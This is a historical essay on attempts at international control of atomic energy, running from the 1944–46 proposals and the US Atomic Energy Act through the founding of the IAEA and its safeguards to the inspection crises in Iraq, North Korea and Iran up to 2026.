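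On 29 September 1944, Kurchatov complained to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, that the state of Soviet atomic work was "completely unsatisfactory". Stalin therefore had less to give up that autumn than at any later time. But he also had less reason to bargain, because he had not yet seen what the weapon could do. His spies had already told him about the American project, so the Americans could not have won much gratitude by revealing it.

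The 1944 proposals also fail the first test, which requires a workable scheme. Bohr had offered no details on inspection, stages, raw materials or existing plants. By March 1945 he was suggesting a standing committee of experts and international control over every major industrial and military enterprise. This was more specific, but it would have required Stalin to open his whole country. On the second test, Roosevelt and Churchill had both said no, and both would have had to change their minds before Stalin's response mattered.

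Truman could have taken a smaller step in July 1945 by raising the prospect of future talks with Stalin. A committee of senior officials under Stimson had recommended telling the Soviets that the bomb existed, and had added that Truman might suggest later talks on how to make it "an aid to peace". After a session of the Potsdam conference, Truman told Stalin about a new weapon of unusual destructive force but did not mention talks. Adding a sentence about them would have had no downside, although it is hard to see how it could have outweighed the bombing of Hiroshima two weeks later.

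Of the proposals from this period, Stimson's most deserves a second look. At Potsdam he had advised using the American monopoly to press for a freer Soviet system, but by September he had decided that this would only cause resentment. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he recommended that the United States, with British support, go directly to Moscow. The three governments would stop making and improving bombs, the Americans would lock away the ones they had, and nobody would use one unless all three agreed. He thought the Soviets would take such an offer more seriously than a scheme debated by many small countries. He admitted that it was a gamble on their good faith and might give them the bomb a little sooner. He thought it mattered little whether they took four years or twenty to get it, as long as they were willing partners when they did.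 He warned that Soviet suspicion would grow if the Americans went on negotiating "with this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip".

Stimson was probably right about tactics, since Soviet diplomats did keep trying to move the question into a body where the great powers had vetoes. But his terms were weak. They included no inspectors, so the Americans could not have checked whether Soviet work had stopped. The Soviet Union would have had to halt with no bombs and no experience of making them, while the United States kept its experience and its bombs, though the bombs would be locked away. Each government would soon have had a reason to leave, so the arrangement would probably have failed the fourth test, which is whether it would have lasted.

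Truman's cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, and some of those present thought that Stimson wanted to hand over the bomb itself. His successor, Robert Patterson, later pointed out in a memorandum, since published by the State Department, that Stimson had not proposed revealing how to make the weapon. Making the offer would have risked little, and the Americans, who were guessing at Soviet intentions, would at least have learned something about them from the reply. They missed that opportunity, although the offer probably would not have led to a treaty.

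Byrnes began to favor negotiation that winter, after finding that the bomb was not making the Soviets easier to bargain with. In December he took a version of Bush's staged plan to a conference of foreign ministers in Moscow. His officials had relaxed the plan so that one stage could begin before the previous one was finished. Stalin agreed to create the UNAEC.

The moment that looks most promising, the foreign ministers' agreement in December 1945 to create an atomic energy commission, left every hard question for the commission to discuss. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) for 23 December records a dispute over who would control the commission. Byrnes had accepted that it would report to the Security Council, but Molotov wanted it to work under the Council's direction too. Byrnes objected that a body that could only make recommendations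 did not need directing. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, suggested letting the Council send it special instructions on security matters. Molotov kept repeating his point until they put the question off and turned to the Baltic straits and the troops in China. Nobody at that meeting discussed what inspectors would see or when the Americans would give up their bombs. The quarrel over the veto had already begun when Baruch sharpened it six months later.

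Between 1944 and 1946, the proposals for international control became more detailed while the political conditions for agreement got worse. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had written a plan that a government could adopt by March 1946. By then, Americans had lost much of their remaining goodwill toward the Soviet Union, because a Soviet spy ring had been discovered and the Soviets had refused to leave Iran on time.

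### Washington or Moscow

Historians disagree about who was more to blame for the failure. Barton Bernstein, Martin Sherwin and Gregg Herken stress American choices: Roosevelt's decision to side with Churchill, who wanted to keep the bomb an Anglo-American monopoly, over Bohr, who wanted openness with the Soviet Union; the belief that the bomb depended on a "secret" that spies could steal or diplomats could trade; and terms that let the United States keep its bombs until international control was fully in place. Holloway and the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko place more of the blame on Stalin.

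The documentary evidence favors Washington's critics. American leaders rejected or shelved one proposal after another before any Soviet official had seen it, so a Soviet refusal cannot excuse them. This shows that they did not try, but to claim that a treaty was lost, the critics must also show that Stalin would have accepted one. Craig and Radchenko argue that Truman began his presidency more inclined to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his, and the Hyde Park note supports them. Their argument counts against the view, held by some, that Roosevelt would have handled Stalin better than Truman did had he lived.

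Those who stress Stalin's role can explain why every version of the plan met the same resistance. According to Craig and Radchenko, whom Zaidi and Dafoe summarise, he did not much fear the bomb or an arms race, and he expected to catch up or to make do with larger armies. He saw scientific exchange as a way to extract American knowledge. But most of the evidence for this account dates from after August 1945, and what Stalin wanted after Hiroshima is a poor guide to what he would have said to a wartime ally a year earlier. Even so, he kept foreign missions out of his country on principle, so he probably would not have welcomed Bush and Conant's inspectors in 1944.

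Zaidi and Dafoe's own verdict is that failure was overdetermined. Better-informed and better-organised policymaking, they think, would probably not have changed the result, and any agreement might have broken down quickly. They list what might have made a difference:

- a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, perhaps under new leaders if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, as the historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated;
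- fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia;
- equal strength in both conventional and atomic weapons, so that a symmetrical bargain was easier to find;
- leaders who looked much further ahead or feared an arms race far more;
- a successful American strike on the Soviet programme, or threats that stopped it.

Under the minimal-rewrite rule, the best counterfactual is the one that changes the historical record least, and nearly all of these change it too much. Stalin's death is the exception, since he was 66 and it would require changing only one man's health. It is much less clear that his successors would have let inspectors in.

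"Overdetermined" may be slightly too strong a word, because it implies that each government would have refused whatever the other did. Gromyko's remark can also be read to mean that Stalin would not give up his bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. Suppose, for illustration, that each leader had a one-in-five chance of accepting a fair deal. The chance of a treaty would have been 4% if their decisions were independent, but 10% if a sincere American offer would have raised Stalin's chance to one in two. A treaty was unlikely in both cases, but in the second, American conduct mattered more than "overdetermined" implies.

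Zaidi and Dafoe treat the episode as a single observation, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome, and they advise readers to learn more from how the people involved reasoned than from how things ended. Their account focuses mostly on American policy because, they say, historians have written far less about Soviet policy.

### The window that Congress used

An important fight over domestic control of atomic energy in the United States ended in a lasting settlement in 1946. In October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which began as a War Department draft and would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic research. Groves, Bush and Conant testified for it, and Oppenheimer accepted it with some misgivings, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge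 rejected it. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the successor to one of the Oak Ridge plants, they objected that the bill kept the army in charge of their research, and they wanted to exchange scientific information freely again now that the war was over.

The scientists lobbied Congress and the newspapers, support for the bill fell away, and Truman dropped it. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut set up a special committee, held daily hearings and introduced a replacement on 20 December, while Byrnes was in Moscow. McMahon's bill would transfer control from the army to a civilian commission. Groves complained that its security provisions were weak and that it included too few soldiers. Congress passed a compromise version, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories at the end of the year.

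McMahon's bill passed the four tests. It was a complete draft, people could understand the choice between military and civilian control without forecasting the technology, and civilian control lasted. It differed from the UN talks mainly on the second test. Groves opposed the bill but had to hand over his plants once it became law, whereas the UNAEC's ten-to-none vote for the American plan that December did not oblige the Soviet Union to hand over anything.

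The Act changed who controlled atomic energy within the United States but did not reduce American power over other countries. It also did not bring the openness that many of its supporters had wanted. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the government ended up classifying all American atomic secrets.

Winning civilian control at home also had drawbacks for international control. Bernstein found that American scientists put far more energy in 1946 into civilian control than into examining their government's plans for international control. The quarrel set Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer against much of the rank and file. It also linked the two issues in party politics, because Republicans who sided with the army on the domestic bill tended to side with it against international control. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the split would have been less stark if Congress had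 settled the domestic question later. But in a paper from the time, which the State Department later published, the military chiefs' planners wanted Congress to settle it quickly, in the interest of sound action abroad.

With more time, the scientists might have improved the American plan by challenging the use of denatured fuel more forcefully, which some of them and Groves criticized as impractical soon after the Acheson-Lilienthal Report came out. But they had influence only in Washington, and lobbying there would not have persuaded Stalin to let foreign engineers run his reactors.

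## How was the IAEA founded after the 1946 plan had failed?

By 1953, the policy the Americans had adopted instead of international control was failing too, because it depended on keeping knowledge and uranium ore scarce and other countries were acquiring both. The 1946 Act barred officials from sharing information about the industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until effective safeguards existed. (Safeguards are accounting and inspection to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.) The United States, Britain and Canada had also set up a joint agency to buy uranium, which for several years bought nearly all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc.

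Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) lists the signs. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested what the Americans took to be a hydrogen bomb, although it was an atomic bomb boosted by fusion. Norway and the Netherlands, which had played no part in the Manhattan Project, had been running a reactor together since 1951. Canada had a large research reactor, and Britain and the Soviet Union were starting work on power stations. American companies had begun to fear losing their markets to the British and Canadians. The French had found uranium at home and decided in 1952 to build large reactors to make plutonium, according to *When the IAEA was born* by Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear chemist who later led his country's delegation in the talks on the agency.

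A treaty like the one proposed in 1946 had also become harder to verify. In 1946 inspectors would mainly have had to find mines and plants. By 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union both had stocks of bombs and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and either could have hidden much of its stock before inspectors arrived. American officials and their allies had concluded that further talks on nuclear disarmament were pointless.

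Both superpowers also changed leaders in 1953, when Eisenhower took office in January and Stalin died in March. A panel under Oppenheimer had warned that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy a hundred American industrial centres, and had urged the president to tell the public. Eisenhower's speechwriter tried to write such a speech, but his first drafts described little except catastrophe. In September Eisenhower thought of asking the nuclear powers to give fissile material to a common pool, which gave the speech a hopeful proposal.

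### A bank for fissile material

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency. The main nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, would give it uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles. The agency would store the material, guard it against seizure, and distribute it for research, medicine, farming and, above all, electricity in countries that were short of power. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small, but he hoped that in time they would begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's stockpiles.

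Eisenhower asked for far less than the United States had in 1946. Unlike the Atomic Development Authority, his bank would hold only what governments chose to give it. The donors would keep their mines, factories and weapons, and no inspector would visit them. Eisenhower presented this as a great virtue, because work could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of any scheme of worldwide inspection. He did not explicitly mention safeguards on the countries that would receive the material.

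The bank had an obvious weakness as a way to disarm. By Fischer's figures, the United States had about 1,200 warheads in 1952 and the Soviet Union about 50. If each had given the bank enough material for 40 warheads, the American arsenal would have gone from 24 times the size of the Soviet one to 116 times. Contributions in proportion to each stockpile would have kept the ratio the same, but the Soviet Union would still have given up material it could barely spare, and both countries could have produced more to replace what they gave. By 1960 the United States had 18,700 warheads and the Soviet Union 1,700.

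Some critics therefore see the speech mainly as propaganda. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, argues that Atoms for Peace gave political cover to the biggest nuclear build-up in American history. The State Department admitted part of this in an internal *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), which credited the speech with helping to counter the Soviet campaign to ban nuclear weapons. That campaign had been winning over world opinion. The United States was then relying more and more on those weapons, since Dulles, the Secretary of State, was threatening "massive retaliation" even against conventional attacks.

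Eisenhower may well have been sincere. He told Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that he mainly wanted to find a new approach to disarmament. But his government soon dropped that aim when the Soviets challenged it. In May 1954 Dulles told Molotov, still the Soviet foreign minister, that the proposal "was not intended as a measure for the control of atomic weapons", although the speech had listed beginning to reduce stockpiles as one of the agency's four purposes.

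### Moscow refuses and Washington goes ahead

Dulles opened private talks with the Soviet ambassador in January 1954. The Soviet government agreed to discuss the agency if every second meeting dealt with a ban on nuclear weapons. Later that month Molotov gave Dulles a draft declaration in which five powers, including communist China, would unconditionally renounce the use of such weapons. Dulles refused to join any conference that treated the Chinese government as having a special responsibility for world peace. In March he sent an outline of the agency anyway.

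Molotov replied on 27 April with two objections. The small amounts of material that governments were likely to give the bank would not reduce the amount going into weapons. Worse, a power station makes plutonium as it runs, so an agency that spread power stations would increase the world's supply of bomb material. The second objection was essentially the one Oppenheimer and his colleagues had raised in 1946 against leaving reactors in national hands. Dulles had not understood it, and Gerard Smith, a State Department official, had to explain to him that Molotov was better informed. When the Soviets later asked how the Americans would stop the material from spreading, Smith and his colleagues could answer only that "ways could be found".

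On 1 May the Americans told the Soviet government that they would set up the agency whether or not the Soviet Union took part. This decision changed the agency's purpose. A bank made sense only if both powers contributed material, because the United States would not run down its stockpile while the Soviet Union kept all of its own. In November Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, suggested that the agency might instead be a clearing house, which could work without Soviet participation. It would match countries that wanted fuel with countries willing to supply it, and the supplier would keep the material until someone needed it.

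The Soviet government began to give way in September, when it offered to examine American ideas on safeguards. On 29 November, seven months after Molotov's refusal, it still wanted a ban on nuclear weapons but no longer insisted on one before negotiating about peaceful uses. A few days later, the General Assembly unanimously endorsed the creation of the agency.

### From eight nations to twelve

Without waiting for the Soviet Union to change its mind completely, the United States started drafting a statute in early 1955 with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. The last four were included because they or their colonies produced uranium. The eight governments planned to agree on a text, found the agency, and only then invite others to join.

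In their draft, the agency resembled a trading company that would buy nuclear fuel and equipment and resell them. A board of sixteen states would run it. Members would only have to pay their share of the budget, unless they took the agency's help, in which case they would also have to accept safeguards. Most of this survived into the final Statute.

On 18 July 1955 the Soviet government sent a note agreeing to join the talks. It promised the agency 50 kg of uranium-235, in a form too dilute for weapons, and offered to take part in a study of safeguards. In *Atoms for Peace*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, date the note to three weeks before a major scientific conference opened in Geneva that August. Goldschmidt remembered the decision as coming soon after the conference. Because the note came first, the excitement at Geneva cannot have caused the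 decision to join, although it may have made the Soviets more cooperative afterwards. On 1 October they accepted the eight-nation draft as a basis for negotiation.

The Geneva conference did much to make other countries want the agency. About 1,500 delegates attended and more than 1,000 papers were presented. Soviet scientists met Western colleagues at a conference abroad for the first time since the war. The French published the method for extracting plutonium from used fuel, until then a closely guarded secret. Strauss had already promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided at Geneva, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within twenty years and so solve the world's energy problems for ever.

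Experts from six countries, including the Soviet Union, stayed on to discuss safeguards but found no solution. One idea was to mix a strongly radioactive substance into the fuel so that inspectors could trace it, but this proved impractical. An American task force estimated that one medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. Officials in Washington were by then asking whether to promote reactors at all. John Hall, who ran international affairs at the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that they should, because withdrawing would embarrass Eisenhower and leave the market to suppliers who worried less about bombs.

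The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the original eight in Washington from February to April 1956. The hardest question before the final conference was who would sit on the board. Donald Sole, the deputy head of the South African delegation, describes the bargaining in the IAEA's *International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), a volume of memoirs. He and Bhabha reached an understanding in advance, and Bhabha then proposed a formula that suited both. The five countries most advanced in atomic technology would have seats for as long as they kept their lead, and so would the most advanced country in each region that had none of the five. This gave seats to India for South Asia and to South Africa for Africa and the Middle East. Sole had the words "including the production of source materials" added to the definition of "advanced", because South Africa had much uranium but little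 other atomic technology. The board grew to 23 members, and the full membership would elect ten of them.

The Soviet Union, India, Czechoslovakia and Australia recorded reservations but voted for the draft as a whole. Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, told Dulles that he expected the four to support it even if the final conference rejected their reservations. The twelve agreed that any change to the draft at that conference would need a two-thirds majority.

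### The fight over plutonium

The conference opened in New York on 20 September 1956. Eighty-two states took part, and 81 eventually approved the Statute. Smith gave the two-thirds rule much of the credit for keeping the draft intact. In a confidential memorandum, *Observations on the IAEA Conference* (Smith, 1956), he noted that about half of some sixty amendments passed, and that the United States had opposed none of those that did. Delegates spent about half their debates on safeguards, which Article XII covered.

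The worst dispute was over Article XII.A.5. A country that used uranium or a reactor from the agency would produce plutonium. Under the twelve-nation draft, the agency could decide how the country used all of that plutonium. It could also require the country to hand over any plutonium beyond what the agency let it keep for specified peaceful purposes. The Americans wanted the agency to have these powers because plutonium had few peaceful uses at the time, so a country that kept all of it would build up a stock of material useful mainly for bombs.

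Bhabha expected India to build an economy on atomic power, and he did not want "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the likely seat of the agency, to control India's fuel. He thought they might refuse permission for political or commercial reasons that had nothing to do with weapons. He also objected that a country that needed help only at the start would remain under inspection permanently. If India used the agency's uranium in one reactor, the plutonium from it could fuel a second, whose plutonium could fuel a third, and safeguards would apply to each generation of fuel.

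Many delegates from poorer countries agreed with Bhabha that the system was unequal, and some likened it to colonialism. States with bombs would never need the agency's help, so they would never have to admit its inspectors. Bhabha also argued that all nuclear aid was potentially military aid, since it let a country move its own resources into weapons. He proposed that the agency should help only countries without weapons programmes. His point about resources was correct, but it was a poor argument for looser safeguards. If fuel from the agency could free a country's own uranium for bombs, inspectors would need to see more of that country's programme.

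India also resisted because it planned to run a reactor on natural uranium and wanted such uranium exempt from safeguards. France supported relaxing the safeguards on it, which Fischer attributes to French resentment of American efforts to keep France from getting the bomb. The Soviet delegate, Georgy Zarubin, said that a promise of peaceful use and regular reports would be enough. He argued that inspection would be meaningful only if it covered every country and came with a ban on nuclear weapons. Smith thought the Soviets cared much more about winning an extra seat for an ally on the commission that would prepare the agency's opening.

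The Soviet Union backed India on Friday 19 October, the day the delegates were due to vote on Article XII. Goldschmidt feared either a deadlock or a narrow American victory, which would have left India and its supporters outside the consensus. He and August Lindt, the Swiss delegate, proposed an amendment that would let a country keep as much plutonium as it considered necessary for research and for reactors it already had or was building. The agency could require it to deposit the rest.

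The Americans asked for 48 hours to decide. Dulles and Strauss considered the amendment, and talks continued through Sunday. The Canadians urged acceptance, while the British resisted. All three governments eventually accepted it, and India agreed that night. Bhabha also stopped pressing his proposal to deny help to countries with weapons programmes. On Monday the conference adopted Article XII with one abstention and no votes against.

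Suppose a country's reactors had produced 10 kg of plutonium, and it needed 2 kg for research and 3 kg for a reactor under construction. Under the earlier draft, it would have needed the agency's permission to keep any of it. Under the compromise, it could keep 5 kg by right, under continued inspection, and the agency could require it to deposit the other 5 kg. If the country later started another reactor that needed plutonium, it could ask for some of its deposit back.

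India gained certainty at little loss to the Americans. Smith judged that the agency had given up only the power to reject a peaceful project because it disliked the design. In exchange, the Statute now explicitly ruled out stockpiles, a matter the earlier text had left to the board. Bechhoefer and Stein thought that, with the technology of the day, countries would have to hand over most of their plutonium anyway. India also accepted safeguards on natural uranium in the agency's projects and on later generations of material. Bhabha's delegation called this acceptance probationary until the great powers either agreed on disarmament or had clearly failed to.

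The rules on inspectors' access caused little trouble compared with the fight over plutonium. Inspectors would have access at any time to any place, record or person connected with the material they had to check. Delegates also accepted Thailand's proposal that a state could ask the agency to apply safeguards to its own activities. Some dismissed this as naive because they could not imagine a government asking for inspectors, and the drafting committee did not bother to settle who would pay for them.

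### Why agreement was possible

Bechhoefer later wrote that "the most significant feature of the negotiations was that they succeeded" (quoted in the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*). They succeeded mostly because their aims were modest. Coe and Vaynman describe a conflict between letting inspectors see enough to verify an agreement and letting them see too much. The IAEA avoided this conflict because it would not inspect either great power unless that country asked for help or volunteered. The Statute also left the Security Council veto unchanged. If a country broke its agreement, the agency could cut off aid and ask for the return of the material it had supplied, but only the Security Council could take stronger action.

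Smith complained that the Soviets had enjoyed a "free ride", with a leading place in the agency without having to contribute anything. These terms also gave them a good reason to join. The United States likewise kept its bombs and its freedom to make more.

The American threat to go ahead alone was probably the main reason the Soviet Union joined. Sole recalled hearing that only this threat had persuaded the Soviets to come to Washington. The timing supports his second-hand account, since the Soviet government dropped its main condition after the Americans decided to proceed, and joined once the eight nations had nearly finished their draft. *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* also finds that Moscow did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy, and saw the agency as a source of influence and scientific contacts.

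The threat was credible because the agency's aims were modest. A Soviet refusal had made the 1946 plan pointless and would have made Eisenhower's bank pointless too. But refusing to join a clearing house would only have left the Soviet Union outside an agency run by its rivals. The Americans therefore passed the second test for an open window, acceptance by those with the power to block, partly by designing an agency that Moscow could no longer block. Soviet absence would still have been a disadvantage for them. Bechhoefer and Stein thought that the members might then have come largely from Western Europe and Latin America.

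The benefits of membership better explain why the other countries signed. In its review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA, the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) stresses that poorer countries badly wanted the reactors, isotopes and training that the agency promised. Yet many delegates expected little from it. At the end of the conference the United States offered the agency 5,000 kg of uranium-235, a hundred times the Soviet pledge, and Smith heard no delegate comment on the offer. Countries friendly to the United States expected to get reactors faster by dealing with Washington directly. Others were starting to realise that what they lacked was the money to build power stations. They joined mainly because membership was cheap and might prove useful.

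The thaw after Stalin's death also helped. Fischer considers such an agreement inconceivable in Stalin's last years, and he is probably right about Soviet participation. But Molotov had refused in April 1954, more than a year after Stalin died, so new leadership alone did not change the Soviet position. The agreement also did not depend on lasting good relations. Smith saw "little or no mutuality of interest" between the two governments even while they worked together on the text. Seventy states signed the Statute on 26 October 1956. Within days, Israel, Britain and France had attacked Egypt, and Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary. Governments still kept ratifying the Statute, and it came into force on 29 July 1957.

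## What did the founding of the IAEA achieve, and what was left out?

The agency opened in Vienna in October 1957. Safeguards applied only to members that took its help or volunteered for them, so its inspectors would have little to do unless the agency became a major nuclear supplier.

Fischer reports that Britain added 20 kg of uranium-235 to the American and Soviet pledges of nuclear material to the IAEA. Only tiny quantities of the promised material ever went to Vienna, and the agency never had to build a store or hire guards. Countries that wanted a reactor found that dealing directly with the seller was quicker and no more expensive. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed 42 bilateral nuclear agreements. These let the administration and Congress choose their partners, whereas the agency had to consider a request from any member, whatever its politics. American officials could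 also correctly point out that the agency had no working safeguards yet.

Mexico and Yugoslavia later bought American power reactors through the IAEA, but the agency was only formally the supplier. When a 1978 US law required the government to renegotiate its nuclear agreements, Yugoslav ministers and ambassadors came to Vienna to demand the agency's support. The director general raised the matter with the American vice-president, who could not change the law.

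A dispute over Western Europe did more damage. In 1958 the six countries of the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM) wanted American reactors and wanted to inspect themselves. Sterling Cole, a former US congressman whom the United States had installed as the agency's first director general despite Soviet objections, protested to Eisenhower. The American member of the agency's Board cabled that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Eisenhower sided with the State Department, which wanted to bind West Germany into a united Western Europe. The resulting agreement kept the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. It also removed the main Soviet reason for supporting safeguards, the chance to have international inspectors in West Germany. For the next five years Soviet delegates mostly sided with India in opposing safeguards.

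### Who sat on the Board, and who escaped inspection

The Board of Governors made most of the agency's important decisions. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada held the five seats for the most advanced countries, and all but Canada had tested a nuclear bomb by 1960. Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia held the regional seats. These seats were almost permanent, but South Africa lost its seat in 1977 because of apartheid.

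Countries with nuclear weapons did not have to show inspectors anything. When East and West began to discuss a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, the IAEA was the obvious body to verify one because it was the only world atomic organisation. But Western governments, especially the United States, insisted that it deal only with peaceful activities. In 1962 the United States invited inspectors to practise at four of its civilian reactors. The Soviet Union first offered to admit inspectors twenty years later, and China's inspection agreement took effect in 1989. These visits could not limit anyone's arsenal, because each government chose which plants to open.

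### How inspectors gained their powers

The IAEA's inspection system more or less began in 1959, when Canada donated three tons of uranium through the agency for a Japanese research reactor. Both governments wanted to give the agency's safeguards something to apply to. By then, the Board had spent 25 meetings arguing about whether to recruit the first safeguards staff. To avoid a similar fight over every shipment, it adopted general rules in January 1961 for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, mostly research reactors. Under a second document, approved that June, a government could reject any inspector, choose the inspector's route and insist on at least a week's notice. Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to check the design of a Norwegian research reactor that ran at almost no power.

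In June 1963 the Soviet Union switched from opposing safeguards to supporting them. Its delegate surprised the Board by saying that his government had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. Relations with Washington had improved after the Cuban missile crisis. Moscow also had reason to regret the extensive help with a bomb it had given China before the two countries fell out. Fischer thinks the underlying cause was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear industry. With Soviet support, the Board approved a new safeguards system in 1965 that covered reactors of any size, and by 1968 had extended it to plants that extract plutonium or make fuel.

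The American bilateral agreements then helped extend the agency's safeguards. As the agreements came up for amendment, the United States told its partners, except those in EURATOM, to accept the agency's inspectors in place of American ones. Every partner but Japan objected strenuously, because they were used to American inspectors and feared that the agency might send nationals of a hostile country. They gave way because they still needed American fuel. By mid-1970 the Board had approved safeguards agreements with 32 states covering 78 reactors, up from 11 states and 36 reactors six years earlier.

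A government could still build its own plant with its own uranium and keep inspectors out. France's first nuclear test in 1960 and China's in 1964 persuaded both superpowers that this was too risky. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, recognised five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised never to acquire a bomb and to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, wherever it came from, while the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. For any country willing to join, this fixed the main defect of the Statute, which was that inspection depended on who had supplied the material or equipment.

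A committee open to all the agency's members wrote a model agreement for the treaty in eight months, finishing in March 1971. Inspectors could now follow nuclear material through a country's whole industry and take their own measurements. But Japan and the EURATOM countries did not want foreign inspectors moving freely through their factories, and they refused to ratify the treaty until they knew the terms. The model agreement therefore limited routine visits to agreed "strategic points" in places the government had declared. To look anywhere else, the agency needed a "special inspection", which required the government's consent or a confrontation in the Board. The agency did not demand one at an undeclared site for more than twenty years. The model agreement also let a country withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a naval reactor, because the treaty banned only nuclear explosives.

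India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The older safeguards agreements banned only the use of material for a "military purpose", so a government could claim that a peaceful explosion was allowed. In 1975 the agency's staff persuaded Spain to confirm in writing that the phrase covered every kind of nuclear explosive, and later agreements included this explicitly. The main exporting countries also began meeting in London to tighten their own rules. One new rule required a buyer that copied an imported plant for making bomb material to put the copy under safeguards too. Under American pressure, France cancelled the sale of such a plant to Pakistan, but Pakistan already had the blueprints.

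### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

Iraq had belonged to the NPT for more than twenty years when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Inspectors had been visiting its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. They checked reactors at one end of the site, while a high bank of earth hid much of the rest, where Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council gave the agency the right to go anywhere in the country without notice. Its teams uncovered three secret programmes to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. They also found that Iraq had left the declared bomb-grade material untouched. The inspection system had worked as designed but missed a programme that employed thousands of people.

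Estimates of how close Iraq had come to a bomb vary widely. The head of the UN's commission thought in 1991 that Iraq could have had enough material for one within 12 to 18 months. A group of American, Russian, British and French weapon designers who examined the captured documents the next year reportedly thought a crude weapon was at least three years away.

Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, told the Board that inspectors needed three things to find secret plants: intelligence about where to look, an undoubted right to go there at short notice, and the Security Council's support. North Korea tested all three almost immediately. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a little plutonium on one occasion. Laboratory analysis showed that it had done so several times, and American satellite pictures revealed two camouflaged buildings of a type used to store nuclear waste. Blix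 demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Security Council invited it to comply. The United States then negotiated a freeze of the programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the main reform prompted by these two failures. A government that signs it must also report activities such as uranium mining, enrichment research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually on a day's notice, and take dust or soil samples that may reveal undeclared work. But signing is voluntary, and *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport, 2022) reports that several governments have refused, arguing that the great powers are making access to nuclear technology too burdensome, much as poorer countries argued in the 1950s.

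### Iran in 2026

Iran is in the NPT and therefore owes the agency access to all its nuclear material, though it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites that autumn, according to a November statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). The war that broke out on 28 February 2026 brought more strikes on nuclear sites, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). The agency had stopped all its field work in Iran that month. By early June it had managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power station, its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board (IAEA, 2026).

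Later in June the warring sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections have hardly resumed since. Bushehr was the only place inspected in the quarter before the Board met in November, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). In late November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack as long as the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) from the state broadcaster's PressTV.

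The IAEA has been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium since June 2025. Iran had enriched it to as much as 60%, so it would contain up to 264 kg of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for a first bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

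Something similar happened in Iraq, where Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start operating under safeguards. Fischer writes that Iraq's clandestine programme apparently began that year. The attack may not have caused it, since he also thinks Iraq already meant to build a bomb. But for ten years inspectors kept returning to what was left of the declared programme while the clandestine work went on nearby. Inspectors today know less about Iran than they thought they knew about Iraq during those years.

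### Did Atoms for Peace spread the bomb?

Roehrlich, whose history of the agency Davenport also reviews, treats its two jobs as a bargain in which the offer of nuclear technology won the support that inspection needed. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, argues that governments settled for the kind of inspection that the planners of 1946 had rejected, and that it failed in the ways those planners had predicted. But she finds that later reformers brought back some of the older principles, such as a right to know about everything nuclear in a country.

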